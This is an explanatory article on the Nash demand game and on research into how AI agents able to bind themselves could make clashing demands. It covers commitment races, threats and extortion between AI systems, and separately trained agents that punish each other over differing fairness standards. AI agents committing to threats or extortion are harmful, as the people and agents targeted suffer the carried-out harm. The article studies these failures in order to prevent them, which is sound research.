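# The Nash demand game as a model of bargaining failure between AI systems

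## What is the Nash demand game, and why can rational players make demands that clash?

The Nash demand game is a model of bargaining from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two players each demand a share of a prize without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the prize, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get the disagreement point, which is the payoffs they receive without a deal. These can be as mild as getting nothing or as bad as a war. The mathematician John Nash used the game in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) as a step towards a theory of what rational bargainers should agree on. Economists also call it "divide the dollar" or "splitting a pie". Some AI researchers use it to explain how capable AI systems could end up in a conflict that none of them wanted.

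### Rules and equilibria

Two players bargain over a prize of 100. Player 1 demands x and player 2 demands y, each between 0 and 100. If x + y ≤ 100, each player gets what they demanded, and nobody gets the rest. If x + y > 100, both players get the disagreement payoff, which for now is 0.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Every exact split of the prize is one. Suppose the demands are 70 and 30. If player 1 drops to 65, it gets 65 instead of 70. If it goes up to 71, the demands no longer fit and it gets 0. Player 2 has no better option than 30 for the same reasons. The argument works just as well for 50 and 50, or for 99 and 1. Demands that add up to less than 100 are not an equilibrium, because either player could also claim what is left over at no risk. Demands that add up to more than 100 are not one either, with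 a single exception. At 60 and 60, for instance, either player could drop to 40 and get 40 instead of 0. The exception is the pair in which both players demand 100, an equilibrium that wastes everything. Against such an opponent nothing earns more than 0, so neither has a reason to move. (That equilibrium disappears if disagreement is worse than 0, since giving in completely then beats a clash.)

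The exact splits are all Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less. The players rank these splits in opposite order. A game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria and conflicting preferences over them is a bargaining problem, and rationality alone does not determine which equilibrium the players should choose.

In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994), a Nobel seminar by Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, the economist Eric van Damme lists the assumptions behind Nash's original defence of equilibrium, including that the players know the solution and that there is only one. But the demand game has many equilibria, so player 1 may expect a 60–40 split and player 2 a 40–60 split. Each then demands 60, the best reply to what it expects, and both get nothing. This is the equilibrium selection problem: when a game has many equilibria,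 players who each follow a different one can all do badly.

Real negotiators talk before they settle, so simultaneous demands may look artificial. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued that if talks end at a fixed hour and the same rules apply to both sides, there is a last moment when each side can still change its offer, and each must then act without seeing what the other does. However long the talks last, they end in a demand game. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, reach the same indeterminacy through commitment. If player 1 can commit to hold out for a share a, player 2 can do no better than to hold out for the rest, whatever a is. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that bargainers can often make such commitments binding. They show that without them, when players take turns making offers and dislike delay, there is one equilibrium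 under fairly general conditions. In it, the players agree immediately, and a more patient player gets a larger share. So the problem arises because players fix their demands before they can respond to each other.

### The demand game as Chicken

Now let each player choose between only two demands, 40 and 60. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 demands 40 | Player 2 demands 60 |
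|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **Player 1 demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The best reply to a demand of 60 is 40, and vice versa. In textbook Chicken, swerving alone is worse than swerving together, whereas here a player who demands 40 gets 40 either way, but the best replies are the same. Biologists call the structure Hawk-Dove, and Connell and Rasmusen use that name in *Splitting a Pie* for bargaining equilibria in which each player mixes over two demands.

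Besides the two equilibria in which one player yields, there is a mixed equilibrium in which each player demands 60 with probability p and 40 otherwise. A player will mix only if both demands have the same expected payoff. Demanding 40 always yields 40, while demanding 60 yields 60 if the other player demands 40, which happens with probability 1 − p, and 0 otherwise. Setting 60(1 − p) = 40 gives p = 1/3. The demands therefore clash in 1 case out of 9, and each player expects only 40, although they could have split the total evenly. The players don't have to actually randomize for this model to apply. As Kuhn and colleagues recount, John Harsanyi showed that one player's mixed strategy can represent the other's uncertainty about what that player will do.

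Suppose a clash is much worse than walking away with nothing, and gives each player −100. The condition becomes 60(1 − p) − 100p = 40, so p falls to 1/8 and the probability of a clash falls to 1/64. But each player still expects exactly 40, because the modest demand guarantees 40 and the bold demand has to be worth the same. The harsher payoff also doesn't help players whose expectations are mismatched. If each is sure that the other will settle for 40, both demand 60, the clash is certain, and each gets −100.

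The risk of a clash depends on which demands are possible and how the prize is shared when demands are compatible. If the possible demands are 10 and 90 and the conflict payoff is 0, the same calculation shows that each player demands 90 with probability 8/9, and about 79% of encounters end in a clash. Connell and Rasmusen prefer a rule under which players with compatible demands share the whole prize in proportion to those demands, so two players who each demand 40 get 50 each. Under that rule, with possible demands of 40 and 60, each player demands 60 with probability 1/5 and expects to get 48, and 4% of encounters end in a clash.

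### Focal points

Schelling thought that people solve such problems with information that the mathematics leaves out. A focal point is an outcome that stands out to both players, and each expects the other to notice it and to expect the same of them. It may be a round number, a precedent or the only river on a map. Schelling gave 40 people what is in effect the demand game. Each wrote down a claim on $100 and would get that amount if the two partners' claims added up to no more than $100. Thirty-six wrote $50.

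Another of Schelling's puzzles shows how much the presentation matters. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must together pay $25 in tax. Each writes down a contribution without talking to the other, and if the total falls short, each owes the full $25. The arithmetic is the same as in a demand game over a $25 refund, but 12 of 16 respondents chose contributions in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most people went back to an equal split.

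These were small, informal samples, and the $50 result is weaker evidence than it looks. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* points out that some payoffs may attract people for reasons unrelated to coordination, such as a liking for equality. Most experiments therefore vary the labels on the options, which standard theory treats as irrelevant. The tax puzzle is somewhat better evidence, since the answer changed while the logic of the game stayed the same. However, incomes introduce a fairness norm of their own.

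The method assumes that both players see the same clue and interpret it the same way. If the poorer taxpayer reasons by income and offers $10, while the richer one reasons by equality and offers $12.50, their offers fall $2.50 short and each owes $25.

Schelling also denied that a lopsided result must come from a mistake. If A and B both confidently expect A to get $80 and B to get $20, B would only lose by asking for more, and an outsider can't find an error in either player's reasoning. If B had instead insisted on $50, something would have gone wrong, but a test of rationality that leaves out symmetry couldn't show which player was at fault.

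### Nash's smoothing argument

Nash wanted to "escape from this troublesome non-uniqueness" by using the mathematical structure alone to pick out one equilibrium. In the original game, demands that total 100 are certain to succeed, while demands that total 100.01 are certain to fail. Nash's idea was to make the players slightly unsure where the limit lies. In van Damme's account, a function h(x, y) gives the probability that the demands x and y are compatible. It equals 1 for every pair that is compatible in the original game and drops quickly towards 0 beyond that. Player 1's expected payoff is then x·h(x, y), and player 2's is y·h(x, y).

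The pair of demands that maximises x·y·h(x, y) is an equilibrium of the blurred game. With y fixed, the x that maximises this product also maximises x·h(x, y), which is player 1's payoff, and the same holds for player 2. If h is regular enough, the game has no other equilibrium. As the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the pair moves to the feasible split with the largest product x·y. For a prize of 100, that split is 50–50, with a product of 2,500, compared with 2,400 for 60–40.

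Each player weighs the gain from a higher demand against what they would lose if bargaining failed. At a 60–40 split, one more unit of demand adds the same risk of failure whichever player asks for it, but player 1 would lose 60 and player 2 only 40. If the risk is small enough that player 1 does not want to lower their demand, player 2 will want to raise theirs. Both players keep their demands only when they have the same amount to lose.

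This argument assumes that the payoffs are utilities in the technical sense, numbers scaled so that a player always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. It also assumes that both players judge the uncertainty in the same way, and that they accept the solution to a slightly different game as a guide to playing this one. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected to the last assumption. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, quote their verdict that the argument was ingenious and mathematically sound, "but we fail to see why it is relevant".

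Duman and Trockel object more sharply that the even split depends on Nash treating both players' risk of failure equally. They smooth the game unevenly, raising h to a different power for each player, which amounts to giving the two players different risks. The surviving equilibrium is then the one that maximises x^α·y^(1−α), where α is a weight between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, the surviving split is 60–40, and any split that gives both players something survives for exactly one value of α. Nash's equal treatment is natural enough when a single event decides whether both demands succeed. Schelling saw the smoothing argument as only one more clue that players might converge on when they have nothing better to go by.

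### When ideas of fairness clash

So far the prize has been worth the same to both players, and an even split has been hard to dispute. Now suppose they can divide the prize in any proportion, but the whole prize is worth 200 to player 1 and 100 to player 2. The feasible utilities u1 and u2 satisfy u1/200 + u2/100 ≤ 1, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). It is no longer obvious which division is fair.

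Players can choose an agreement using a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for all players together. The agreement with the highest score is that rule's bargaining solution. Four such rules are common. In them, a player's "gain" is its payoff minus its disagreement payoff.

| Solution | What it maximises | Agreement (u1, u2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The product of the two gains | (100, 50) |
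| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The smaller gain, after dividing each player's gain by the most it could have gained | (100, 50) |
| Egalitarian | The smaller gain | about (66.7, 66.7) |
| Utilitarian | The sum of the gains | (200, 0) |

The first two solutions split the prize equally, the egalitarian solution gives player 2 two thirds of it, and the utilitarian solution gives player 1 all of it.

The Nash solution also has an older justification than the smoothing argument. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumed highly rational bargainers with equal skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and set conditions for a solution. It should leave no joint gain unused, and it should treat the players alike when the situation is symmetric. If the set of possible deals shrinks but the chosen deal is still available, the choice should not change. Multiplying a player's utility by a positive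 number should not change the deal either, because the scale of utility has no meaning. Only the product rule meets all of these conditions. In the example, halving player 1's numbers turns the feasible set into u1 + u2 ≤ 100, which is symmetric, so the solution there is (50, 50). Undoing the rescaling gives (100, 50).

An egalitarian rejects that step. If a unit of utility means the same for both players, halving one player's numbers discards the information that fairness depends on. If the units cannot be compared, neither "equal gains" nor the sum that a utilitarian maximises has any meaning. The players' preferences over deals do not settle whether the units can be compared.

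Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. Their solution agrees with Nash's here, but the two differ if player 2 can never get more than 50. The Nash solution stays at (100, 50), since that deal is still possible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (133.3, 33.3), because player 2's highest possible payoff has fallen and player 1's has not.

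In the original example, player 1 might follow the Nash solution and demand 100, while player 2 follows the egalitarian solution and demands 66.7. Together they demand about 117% of the prize, so both get nothing. If they swap principles, player 1 demands 66.7 and player 2 demands 50. These demands are compatible, but they leave a sixth of the prize unclaimed. A utilitarian player 1 demands 200, which clashes with any positive demand from player 2.

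## Why might AI systems that can bind themselves make incompatible demands?

Binmore and colleagues doubted that bargainers can often bind themselves to a demand, but software may be better at this than people. A developer could deploy an agent that never accepts less than a set share and let others inspect its code. That would be a credible commitment, meaning one that binds future conduct and that the other side has reason to believe.

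Much of the work on this possibility comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale. The Center believes that some of the largest risks of such suffering come from agents that cause it on purpose. An AI system would rarely have a reason to do this, except as part of a threat. A threat works by targeting what the other side most wants to avoid, which may be suffering if the other side cares about it. The threatener gains nothing by carrying out the threat, but it will do so if it has bound itself to and the target refuses.

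### Commitments as a game of Chicken

In the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) expects AI to change bargaining in three ways. AI systems may be able to make commitments that people could not make credible, to modify themselves or create successors, and to model other agents better, for instance by reading their code. These abilities work together, because an agent can bind itself by rewriting its own goals, but this only influences others if they can check it.

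Once a target has refused an ordinary threat, carrying it out harms the threatener and can no longer change the target's choice, so a target that understands this will refuse. A threatener can avoid this problem by visibly removing its own option to back down, and it has reason to do so early. In Chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but only if the other driver hasn't already done the same. Researchers call the resulting rush to commit first a commitment race. Clifton is unsure whether transparency would slow this race. Transparency may let a country notice a rival's doomsday device before it is finished, but it also gives a driver more reason to throw out the wheel, because the other driver can see it happen.

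A later agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in 60% before either learns of the other's demand. The demands then add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down. This is a Nash demand game even if the two systems act at different times, because each commits before it learns of the other's commitment.

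Clifton models clashing commitments as a game of Chicken and does not use the name "Nash demand game". A player defects by committing to carry out a threat unless the other side meets its demands, and cooperates by making no such commitment. If both cooperate, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both defect, each gets −10. In the mixed equilibrium, each side commits with probability 1/10, so both commit in 1 case out of 100. Each side's expected payoff is −0.1, which is less than the 0 it would get if neither could commit.

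In an example called "Careful commitments", Clifton sketches a way for two agents that want the same prize to avoid incompatible demands. An agent can threaten to punish the other unless it agrees to a particular split, instead of demanding the whole prize. The agent will prefer this commitment if the split gives it more than it expects from playing Chicken. Chicken has three equilibria, so it isn't obvious what the agent should expect, but Clifton suggests using the payoffs of the mixed one. In the earlier game with possible demands of 40 and 60 and a clash payoff of 0, that is 40 each, so both agents would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40. They then need a bargaining solution, such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's, to pick one of these splits. If both use the same solution, they commit to the same split and neither carries out its threat.

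Clifton admits that this mechanism is brittle because it rests on a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, which fails if the agents use different bargaining solutions or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. Suppose the first agent's rule awards the first agent 55, and the second agent's rule awards the second agent 52. Both would do better under either split than in Chicken, but their claims add up to 107, and each has bound itself to punish the other. Clifton suggests committing to a more robust procedure instead, such as taking turns to make offers, though the agents would then have to agree on the procedure.

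The benchmark of 40 is also open to doubt. An agent that is sure the other will yield expects 60 from Chicken, so it sees a commitment to an even split as a loss of 10.

### When developers choose the agents

If the people who build the agents could agree on a common standard, the agents would not have to find one on their own. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) models deployment as a game between principals, the people, companies or states that AI agents act for. Each principal's only move is to deploy a learning agent, which acts for it from then on. The payoffs depend on how the agents behave over time. Clifton assumes that each agent's reward captures exactly what its principal values, so no bargaining failure in this game comes from agents pursuing the wrong goals.

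Ideally, the agents would maximise a welfare function that all the principals accept, and no principal could gain by deploying a different agent. But many sets of agents can satisfy the second condition. Clifton illustrates this with an asymmetric version of Chicken that two players repeat indefinitely. When only player 1 yields, player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2. When only player 2 yields, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1. Player 1 can guarantee itself −1.5, and player 2 can guarantee itself −1. The folk theorems imply that every achievable pair of average payoffs above these levels is an equilibrium outcome. To sustain one, the players follow a sequence of moves that produces those averages and punish any departure from it for many rounds.

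Several of these equilibria look fair. If the players take turns yielding, player 1 averages 1.75 and player 2 averages 0.5. If player 1 yields twelve times for every seven that player 2 does, both average about 0.9. Player 2 might ask for still more, arguing that it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it.

Suppose one company trains its agents to take turns and another trains its agents to equalise payoffs. Each company's agents do well among themselves, and none could gain by deviating. But when an agent from the first company plays as player 1 against an agent from the second, in some rounds each will expect the other to yield. Neither does, and each punishes the other for what it treats as a violation. Clifton concludes that developers cannot establish that an agent is safe by examining it in isolation, because its behaviour depends on how others have designed the agents it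 meets.

Even agents that agree on a welfare function could face a related danger, which Clifton calls the prior selection problem. An agent's prior is the probability it assigns to something before seeing further evidence. Suppose one agent threatens another, and the target doesn't know whether the threatener has really bound itself to act. If the target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out, it should give in only if it thinks the commitment has more than a 20% chance of being real. A threatener that can commit will do so if it believes the target's estimate is above 20%. If it thinks the estimate is 30% when it is actually 10%, it commits, the target refuses, and both get their worst outcome. This cannot happen with a shared prior. At 10% the threatener doesn't commit, and at 30% the target gives in, so extortion can still succeed.

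To give the agents a shared prior, Clifton proposes that the principals agree in advance on a formula that measures how well an estimate fits the evidence both agents have seen. The agents would then use whichever estimate fits best. Averaging the estimates the agents report would be unreliable, since the target would want to understate its own.

Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, objected in the comments under Clifton's post that principals who can coordinate this closely could deploy one agent instead of two. Even if they had to deploy two, they could give both the same prior and the same equilibrium. He thought the selection problems arise only when agents don't know who their partner is. The newsletter included only this last point, that what an agent should do depends heavily on its partner and a wrong guess can lead to arbitrarily large losses.

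Clifton had already acknowledged in the post that building a single agent would remove the need for enforcement, but thought it unclear how likely the principals were to go that far. They might still agree on something narrower, such as a bargaining procedure for the highest-stakes encounters. Another commenter noted that people may want many separate agents to avoid having a single point of failure or giving one principal all the power. Shah's objection is right about principals who can agree on everything, but narrower agreements remain useful to those who cannot.

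### Would transparent agents coordinate by themselves?

Perhaps sufficiently capable agents would avoid clashes without help from their developers. Political scientists usually explain wars between rational states by private information, such as a state's true military strength, or by the inability to commit to a settlement. AI systems that can inspect each other might overcome both obstacles. Game theorists study such agents with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this can produce cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player would otherwise do better by defecting. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise.

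This solution works because both players want to move from mutual defection to the same alternative, but in a demand game they want different alternatives. If one program accepts a 50–50 split and the other a 60–40 split, and each accepts only from an exact copy of itself, they will not reach an agreement.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) builds on program games but drops several of their assumptions. Two agents prepare to negotiate over some resource. They can commit to programs all at once or step by step, and they can open or close channels through which they learn about each other's commitments. Once each agent knows which program the other has chosen, the programs bargain. They may agree, or they may lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70% of the resource, in which case each agent does whatever its program prescribes for a failed negotiation. A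 program's demand can depend on the other program. For example, it could demand everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on half.

DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that there is no private information, which removes the two usual explanations for war. The model also leaves out reputation, since only two agents interact, and it does not represent the choices of human developers. A follow-up post later in 2026, *Taboo "equilibrium"*, asks why agents with these abilities would still fail to make compatible demands. DiGiovanni claims only that they might fail, and rejects the idea that clashes, or even the decision to risk them, are inevitable.

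B could read A's program before choosing its own, and then make a compatible demand. But an agent that looks first probably does so in order to adapt, so A has reason to include a clause that demands more if B has looked. B must then choose between looking, which is safe but leads to a worse deal, and committing without looking. Suppose B would get 30 if it looked, and demands 50 if it doesn't. If B gets 0 when the demands clash, not looking is better whenever B thinks the probability that A will accept is above 60%. If B gets −100, that probability must be above about 87%. B needs more confidence when conflict is worse, but a confident enough agent will still take the risk.

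A's clause makes sense only if agents that look first tend to give way. If an agent could prove that it had looked and still would not give way, A would have no reason to ask for more.

B could instead choose its program without knowing A's, but have the program start with a high demand and lower it if it is incompatible with A's demand. A can exploit this too. If B's program demands 60 but drops to 40 when the demands clash, A can use a program that detects this and demands 60 without risk. B may therefore prefer a program that doesn't back down, and A may reason the same way about its own program.

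Some decision theories tell an agent to treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, or even as determining it. Two agents that reason the same way could then both make a fair demand, each confident that the other will do the same. DiGiovanni replies that a shared decision theory is not enough. The agents might still start with different evidence, notice different evidence about each other, model the situation differently, or take different shortcuts where the ideal calculation is too hard. DiGiovanni sees no pressure strong enough to make all capable agents alike in these respects.

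### Should one expect an equilibrium?

In the 2020 posts, Clifton looks for agents that are in equilibrium with each other. DiGiovanni thinks researchers should stop taking equilibrium for granted. It requires each agent to predict the other correctly, which would be difficult because the range of possible conditional commitments is enormous. B's dilemma about looking first shows that an agent can also have a reason to avoid learning what the other will do. DiGiovanni knows of no standard defence of equilibrium that takes this reason into account.

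Rational agents might reach equilibrium by learning from each other's past behaviour, and the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that this can happen. DiGiovanni answers that past behaviour may be a poor guide to a new and far more serious negotiation. Each system made its earlier choices using beliefs it has since revised, often with less at stake and perhaps with more outside enforcement, so it is unclear how the other should extrapolate from them.

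Another defence is that a rational agent can predict others by asking what it would do in their place. This assumes that there is only one rational thing to do, an assumption van Damme also found in Nash's original argument. DiGiovanni instead expects rational agents to fall into several clusters and to predict accurately only the agents in their own cluster. Against the claim that agents play equilibria in practice, DiGiovanni points out that people often depart from them even in much simpler games.

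DiGiovanni prefers to treat each agent as an individual making a decision under uncertainty, and to ask what it could plausibly believe about the other and why. This is close to Shah's remark that the problem is not knowing one's partner. The approach doesn't yield an estimate of how often demands will clash, since the probabilities calculated from mixed equilibria depend on the assumption that DiGiovanni rejects. The argument shows that capability and transparency do not guarantee agreement, but the chance of a clash could still be small.

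### Does a clash have to destroy everything?

A commenter on DiGiovanni's model suggested replacing the all-or-nothing rule with commitments under which both sides lose only part of their shares when their demands are incompatible. Suppose each side commits to taking 51%. Each then destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Each side's loss increases the penalty it imposes on the other, so both end up with 47%.

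The extra penalty discourages bluffing. Without it, an agent could demand 70%, hoping the other wants only 30%, and still keep 49% if the other wanted 51%. The extra penalty reduces that to 28%.

Under the same rule, two agents that each lock in a demand for 60% get 20% each instead of nothing. The game is still Chicken, because an agent facing a firm demand for 60% gets 40% by giving in and 20% by standing firm. In the mixed equilibrium between demanding 40% and demanding 60%, each agent now makes the high demand half the time, so demands clash in 1 case out of 4 instead of 1 in 9. Each agent still expects 40%, because the milder penalty leads both to make the high demand more often, and the extra clashes cancel the benefit.

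Agents that simply misjudge each other gain from the rule, since each keeps 20% after a clash that would otherwise have left them with nothing. DiGiovanni's model allows such a rule because each agent chooses in advance what it will do if bargaining fails. But both sides have to adopt it, because an agent that responds to overlapping demands with measured penalties can still lose everything to one that responds with war.

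## What happens when separately trained agents have different standards of fairness?

Clifton's two companies, one training its agents to take turns and the other to equalise payoffs, were hypothetical. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, including Clifton, trained agents like these and made them play each other. They use the term "normative disagreement" for situations where principals have trained their agents on different welfare functions, each reasonable on its own.

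### Which games leave room for disagreement?

A pure coordination problem has several Pareto-optimal equilibria, and the players don't mind which one they reach. For example, two players each get 1 if they choose the same one of two options, and 0 otherwise. They may still choose different options, perhaps because a message gets lost, but neither has a reason to resist the other's choice.

The standard small example of a bargaining problem is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 2. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are 2 and 3, and if they go to different concerts, both get 0. The game is symmetric, meaning that if the players can reach a pair of payoffs, they can also reach that pair swapped. They can choose a concert by flipping a fair coin that both can see. Each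 then has an expected payoff of 2.5, the total is as high as possible, and none of the four common welfare functions ranks any other outcome higher.

Stastny and colleagues then change the payoffs so that Bach gives 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives 2 and 2.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
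| Fair coin | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A utilitarian picks Bach, an egalitarian picks Stravinsky, and the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin between them. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also the coin toss, since it gives each player, on average, three quarters of the most it could get. The players can still toss a coin, but now only some standards of fairness recommend it. A utilitarian can object that it lowers the total payoff, and an egalitarian can object that it gives player 2 an average of 1.5 instead of 2.

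Welfare functions rule out some equilibria. Suppose the players must choose between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial welfare function doesn't depend on which player gets which payoff, so it gives (1, 11) the same score as (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both players. Player 2 therefore can't defend (1, 11) as fair. This kind of argument can't settle the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2).

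### How the experiment worked

Two of the team's four games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, are social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour, so the two do best together if each takes only its own colour.

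The other two games are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is a repeated Bach or Stravinsky game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2). The other is a new version of the Coin Game in which players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, and others only alone. Taking every joint coin produces the highest total but favours one player. A standard that also gives weight to equality therefore lets the disadvantaged player occasionally take a coin alone without being punished.

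The agents learned with one of two algorithms. An ordinary learner makes small changes to its policy to raise its own reward, treating the other agent as fixed. An agent using LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness") also calculates how its change would affect the other agent's next learning step, and favours changes that steer this step to its own advantage. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, so in the bargaining games the researchers sorted the trained agents by the welfare function their behaviour came closest to maximising.

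The second algorithm, amTFT(w), is a form of tit-for-tat that takes a welfare function w as an input. Before play, it learns a cooperative policy that maximises w and a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward. The agent then follows the cooperative policy and compares what the partner earns with what the partner would have earned by cooperating. If the partner has profited from deviating, the agent switches to the punishment policy, simulates future play to decide how long to punish, and then resumes cooperating. The experiments used two welfare functions with amTFT(w), a utilitarian one and one that subtracted a penalty for inequality from the players' total reward.

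In self-play, agents that had trained together played each other. In cross-play, the partners had trained separately, with either the same welfare function or different ones. To compare results across games, the researchers scored each pair from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (the best possible result) by each welfare function in the experiment and kept the higher score, so a pair isn't penalised for settling on one standard rather than another. If two agents meet at the Bach concert in half the rounds and miss each other in the rest, they earn half of the utilitarian maximum and score 0.5.

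### Results

In the two social dilemmas, separately trained agents typically still cooperated. In the bargaining problems, cross-play scores dropped slightly when agents had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. For example, all agents trained with LOLA cooperated with agents from other runs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Bach or Stravinsky different runs settled on different concerts, so agents from those runs failed to meet.

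The amTFT agents failed in two ways. In Bach or Stravinsky, one agent kept choosing Bach and the other Stravinsky. Neither gained from the mismatch, so neither punished the other, but they also had no alternative policy to try. In the asymmetric Coin Game, agents mistook some of their partner's moves for defection and punished them, even though the partner was following an impartial standard of fairness.

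Different standards did not always lead to conflict in that game. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.92 when the favoured player was inequality-averse and its partner was utilitarian, but only 0.12 when the standards were swapped. The likely reason is that an inequality-averse favoured player tolerates its partner taking coins alone and a utilitarian partner doesn't try to, whereas after the swap the disadvantaged player takes coins that its partner regards as stolen. The Nash and egalitarian demands in the earlier example were likewise compatible in one assignment and incompatible in the other.

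Some of the results look cleaner than training would normally produce. In Bach or Stravinsky, utilitarian training sometimes produced agents that settled on the egalitarian concert, and the team discarded them. In practice, a developer might deploy such an agent without noticing. In the asymmetric Coin Game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian agents. The team labelled those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian" and found that mixed pairs did little worse than matched ones. The two groups differed so little that this comparison is weak evidence either way. The team also dropped LOLA runs in this game if neither agent became competent at collecting coins.

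### Agents that accept more than one standard

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that can change their standard in response to their partner, which they call norm-adaptive. Their algorithm amTFT(W) takes a set W of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a function from W, at random or by preference, and follows the cooperative policy for it.
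2. If the partner seems to be cooperating by a different welfare function, the agent draws again from W.
3. If the partner is defecting, the agent punishes it, as before.

An agent should check whether its counterpart is using a different standard of fairness before punishing it, so that it doesn't punish an honest disagreement. Suppose both agents accept the same two standards but start with different ones. If both choose again at random after each mismatch, they have an even chance of matching each time, and one pair in eight still disagrees after three redraws.

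In Bach or Stravinsky, these agents failed to coordinate only when there was no welfare function they both accepted. They don't need to have the same favourite. If one agent accepts the utilitarian and Nash solutions and the other accepts the egalitarian and Nash solutions, they could agree on the Nash solution and toss the coin.

In the asymmetric Coin Game, the mixed pair that had scored 0.12 reached 0.69 when the inequality-averse agent also accepted the utilitarian standard, and 0.91 when the utilitarian agent also accepted the inequality-averse standard. Stastny and colleagues argue that adding standards to an agent's set leaves both players at least as well off, but their scores don't fully support this. A utilitarian agent scored 0.82 with another utilitarian but 0.69 with an agent that accepted both standards, perhaps because the flexible agent sometimes started with the wrong standard.

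### The cost of flexibility

A flexible agent is easy to exploit. In Bach or Stravinsky, if player 1 accepts either concert and player 2 accepts only Stravinsky, they go to Stravinsky, and player 1 gets 2 per round instead of 4. A principal who expects to meet flexible agents therefore has a reason to deploy a rigid one. But two rigid agents with different standards get nothing, so the choice between flexibility and rigidity is itself a game of Chicken.

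Better design cannot remove this tradeoff. Stastny and colleagues consider two welfare functions, w and w′, and policies that maximise each of them in equilibrium. Write Vᵢ(w, w′) for player i's payoff when player 1 follows its policy for w and player 2 follows its policy for w′. Then:

Vᵢ(w, w′) ≤ min{Vᵢ(w, w), Vᵢ(w′, w′)}

Let w be utilitarian and w′ egalitarian. If both players follow the egalitarian standard, player 1 gets 2. If player 1 could get more than 2 by playing its utilitarian policy against the same partner, it would do so, and the egalitarian outcome would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 can't get more than the 1 it would receive under the utilitarian standard. Each player therefore gets at most what it would have got by giving in. (Stastny and colleagues state the bound for any two standards, but the equilibrium argument proves it only if each player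 follows the standard that suits it better, as here.)

Player 2's agent could avoid the clash by switching to Bach whenever its partner insists, which gives payoffs of 4 and 1. But then player 1 has no reason to accept Stravinsky, so player 2's agent can no longer enforce the egalitarian outcome. Agents that never switch can do much worse than the bound allows. If each punishes a deviation permanently, player 1 chooses Bach forever, player 2 chooses Stravinsky forever, and both get 0.

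These results come from small neural networks playing simple games. The agents knew each other's rewards exactly, and the researchers chose the welfare functions and wrote the switching rule by hand. If agents didn't know each other's rewards, they would find it harder to distinguish a partner that has a different standard of fairness from one that is only pretending to have it.

### Do language models make incompatible demands?

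Stastny and colleagues suggested that future agents might resolve disagreements over fairness by discussing which principles to use. Language models can at least hold such a discussion, and researchers have since tested them in many bargaining games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covered 38 games, including the Nash demand game. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, and their average demands ranged from about 32% to 51% of the prize. Two models at the top of this range would demand 102% between them, while two at the bottom would leave 36% unclaimed. Most models demanded less than half on average, although averages can hide individual clashes. How often a model cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not predict how much it demanded. Nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, so their results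 don't show how they would bargain with each other.

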